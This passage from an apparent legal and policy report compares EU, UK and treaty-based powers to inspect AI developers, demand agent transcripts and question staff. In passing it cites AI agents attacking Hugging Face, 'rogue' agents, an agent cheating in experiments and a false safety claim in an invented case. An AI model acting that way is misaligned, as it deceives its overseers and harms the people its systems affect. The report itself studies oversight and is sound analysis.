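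Article 69 of the Digital Services Act provides a broader inspection power. The Commission can enter a platform's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms and data handling, and question staff. It can also inspect other businesses that may have relevant information, which could include a cloud supplier. Article 75a, by contrast, reaches only the operator of the AI system, which usually excludes a company that only rents out chips. But the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines, and inspections are limited to cases involving those that the Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act would not cover safety research on an unreleased model.

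Inspectors may find little in a European office if the researchers and servers are in California. The Commission met a related problem when it inspected the online retailer Temu in Ireland in December 2025 under a different law. According to Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to provide several items the Commission asked for, including information about Temu's IT systems. EU officials can sometimes obtain data stored abroad, however. In 2024 the General Court refused to suspend an order requiring European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to hand over staff emails held on servers in China.

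Employees do not answer EU inspectors under oath. Under EU case law, a company must answer factual questions but does not have to admit that it broke the law. For example, it would have to say who opened the agents' write-up, but not whether approving it was an offence.

The platform engineer in the invented case could approach the AI Office himself. The office's public complaint form excludes breaches of the main duties on model providers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, but the office has a separate confidential tool for whistleblowers. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. That law might not help him much if he worked in San Francisco, because American law would normally govern a dispute over his dismissal.

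### Models that stay inside the company

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases, such as HPIM, the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question and contrasts the Act with California's SB 53, which expressly covers internal use. The July 2026 amendments did not resolve the question.

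Several of the Act's provisions support leaving such models out. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the rules on models apply to companies that place them on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), quoted in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the Commission could not ask for HPIM's logs under Article 91.

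The case for applying the EU AI Act to agents that developers use internally relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Even then, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Apollo Research argues that internal agents meet this condition.

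Apollo Research also considers the exception for scientific research narrow. It borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research as controlled work on a laboratory scale, separate from product development. A model built only to study how neural networks work might qualify, but one that helps train the developer's next commercial product would not. However, the Commission could adopt a wider definition of scientific research that includes very large projects.

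The argument for inclusion has two weaknesses. First, recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and recital 97 itself excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Second, the Act defines "putting into service" for a company's own use as use in the EU, so an agent that runs on American servers for American researchers may not meet the definition. It might if the developer gave its results to staff in Dublin or Paris, since some provisions apply when an AI system's output is used in the EU.

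The Commission has a better argument in the invented case, because the developer released the model its agents had studied. Once the model is on the market, its provider must be able to show that it assessed the risks, including those from development. Article 2(8) may have exempted the experiment from the Act's duties at the time, but it probably does not protect records of the experiment that the provider now relies on. The Commission could therefore request the agents' transcripts even if the agents ran on an unreleased model. It would have much more trouble getting access to the model the agents ran on.

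If a developer used HPIM only for internal research and no released model depended on the results, the Commission would have a weak case for investigating. It could still ask how the developer protects its released models from theft or tampering by its own agents. But it would have no clear right to investigate even if an unreleased agent cheated in thousands of experiments.

### The first requests

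The Commission made its first reported use of the new powers in August 2026. A spokesman said it had written to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The information requests followed the hacking incidents involving AI models.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relying on reporting by Euractiv, describes two sets of requests. The first went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The second went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. Borak says the requests to this larger group also covered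 safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

The Commission did not name the recipients. It skipped some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The reported questions included no request for agent transcripts or for details of research done by agents. By 9 September, when Nemko Digital published its account, the Commission had not announced any evaluation or fine.

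A shortage of staff may limit how well the AI Office can use its powers. The Next Web reports that its unit for evaluating advanced models has 36 people. Split equally among five developers, that is about seven each, far fewer than the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the biggest banks. Before its powers took effect, the office also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Fines should make access easier to get, but the office will still need people who can use it. Christoph cites a recommendation that the team supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

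The office also depends on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog". Providers must report serious incidents, but they are the first to judge which incidents qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight is poorly suited to AI agents. A yearly request would reveal very little about work that changes daily, so the Commission would do better to request an index of agent runs every month and choose some to examine.

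### The UK's data protection powers

The UK has no law on frontier AI, although the government promised in July 2024 to seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot force them to give it access. After the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, a British regulator said only that it was monitoring developments, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*.

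The strongest British powers that apply to AI developers generally belong to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. New powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 let it demand technical reports on models and summon witnesses, as Hersey (2026) reports in *UK data watchdog to use new powers*. A company may have to pay for an approved expert to write the report. The regulator can summon current and former employees if it suspects a breach. Anyone who lies to it commits an offence.

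The regulator could already demand information and enter premises, with a warrant if necessary. Destroying information to keep it from the regulator after receiving a demand is an offence. Together, these cover most of the powers an AI regulator would want, but only for investigating the use of personal data.

In the invented case, the regulator could act if the 50 test scenarios contained real customers' messages. Copying those messages into the training data might breach data protection law, so the regulator could interview the researcher about the copying and ask an expert to trace the messages. It could not investigate the false safety claim for its own sake. If the developer had invented all the scenarios and no other personal data was involved, the regulator would have no role.

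Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also offers a precedent for questioning agents. It lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to show it algorithms working in real time or the results of a test that Ofcom specifies. This power covers the online services Ofcom regulates, such as social media and search engines, but not a developer's internal research. Parliament could give an AI regulator a similar power to specify questions for a preserved agent.

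### Inspection by treaty

IAEA inspectors enter a country because its government has agreed to let them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, and each signs a separate agreement that sets out what inspectors can examine. Short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol require the government to agree to that protocol as well. Each government must use its own laws to make sure operators cooperate.

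A government can also withdraw its consent. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections. The United States voluntarily accepts them at some civilian sites and can exclude any that matter to national security. The United States and China might both want the same exception in an AI treaty. Most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries, so broad exceptions would defeat much of the AI treaty's purpose.

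The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer model for AI, because its inspectors routinely visit private factories. The convention also lets a member demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory if it suspects a violation. No country is known to have used this right since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because governments fear that others would demand inspections in return.

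An AI treaty would first have to define what countries must declare. Governments could declare large data centres and the number of chips in each, but those figures would not show how much of the computing went to research agents. A treaty on agent research would therefore also need to cover job records and some transcripts, and to set the number of agents or amount of computing at which a project must be declared.

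The treaty would also need rules on copying, since seals work poorly for model weights. Inspectors could record digital fingerprints and rerun declared experiments on the developer's machines. These checks could expose false declarations but would not reveal a secret copy running elsewhere.

Governments would have to agree on the inspectors. A country can reject individual IAEA inspectors, and the United States would probably reject Chinese inspectors seeking to read an American developer's code. A treaty would need to stop countries from using such objections to block inspections altogether. It would also have to set out what happens when a country refuses an inspection, since an international agency cannot search a data centre without the host country's consent.

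No agreement to create an international inspectorate is close. The Next Web reports that 29 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, but says its plans contain few specifics. Regulators could more easily begin by sharing evidence. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. If an American agency obtained an agent's transcript and the Commission tested the model checkpoint the agent ran on, a confidentiality agreement could let them compare results without an inspectorate.

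The table compares the powers available under European and British law. No treaty in force provides any of them for AI research.

| Power | AI Act: rules on models | AI Act: inspection of AI systems (Article 75a) | Digital Services Act | UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding records | Yes, if needed to assess compliance; doubtful for models that stay in-house | Yes, but few duties apply to research agents | Yes, for designated platforms and search engines | Yes, where personal data is involved |
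| Preserving evidence | No express power; perhaps interim measures or binding commitments | Orders to retain data and documents | Orders to retain documents | An offence to destroy information after a demand |
| Securing and running checkpoints | Access to weights and system state; no duty to keep old versions; retraining uncertain | Orders for access to AI systems | Access to algorithms, for the platform's own duties | Possibly through an expert's technical report |
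| Entering premises | No | Yes, the operator's premises in the EU | Yes, including some other businesses | Yes, with a warrant if necessary |
| Interviewing staff | No power to compel individuals | Questions to staff during an inspection | Questions to staff during an inspection | Yes, if the regulator suspects a breach |
| Questioning agents | Probably, as part of an evaluation | Possibly, through access to the system | No express power | Possibly through an expert's technical report |
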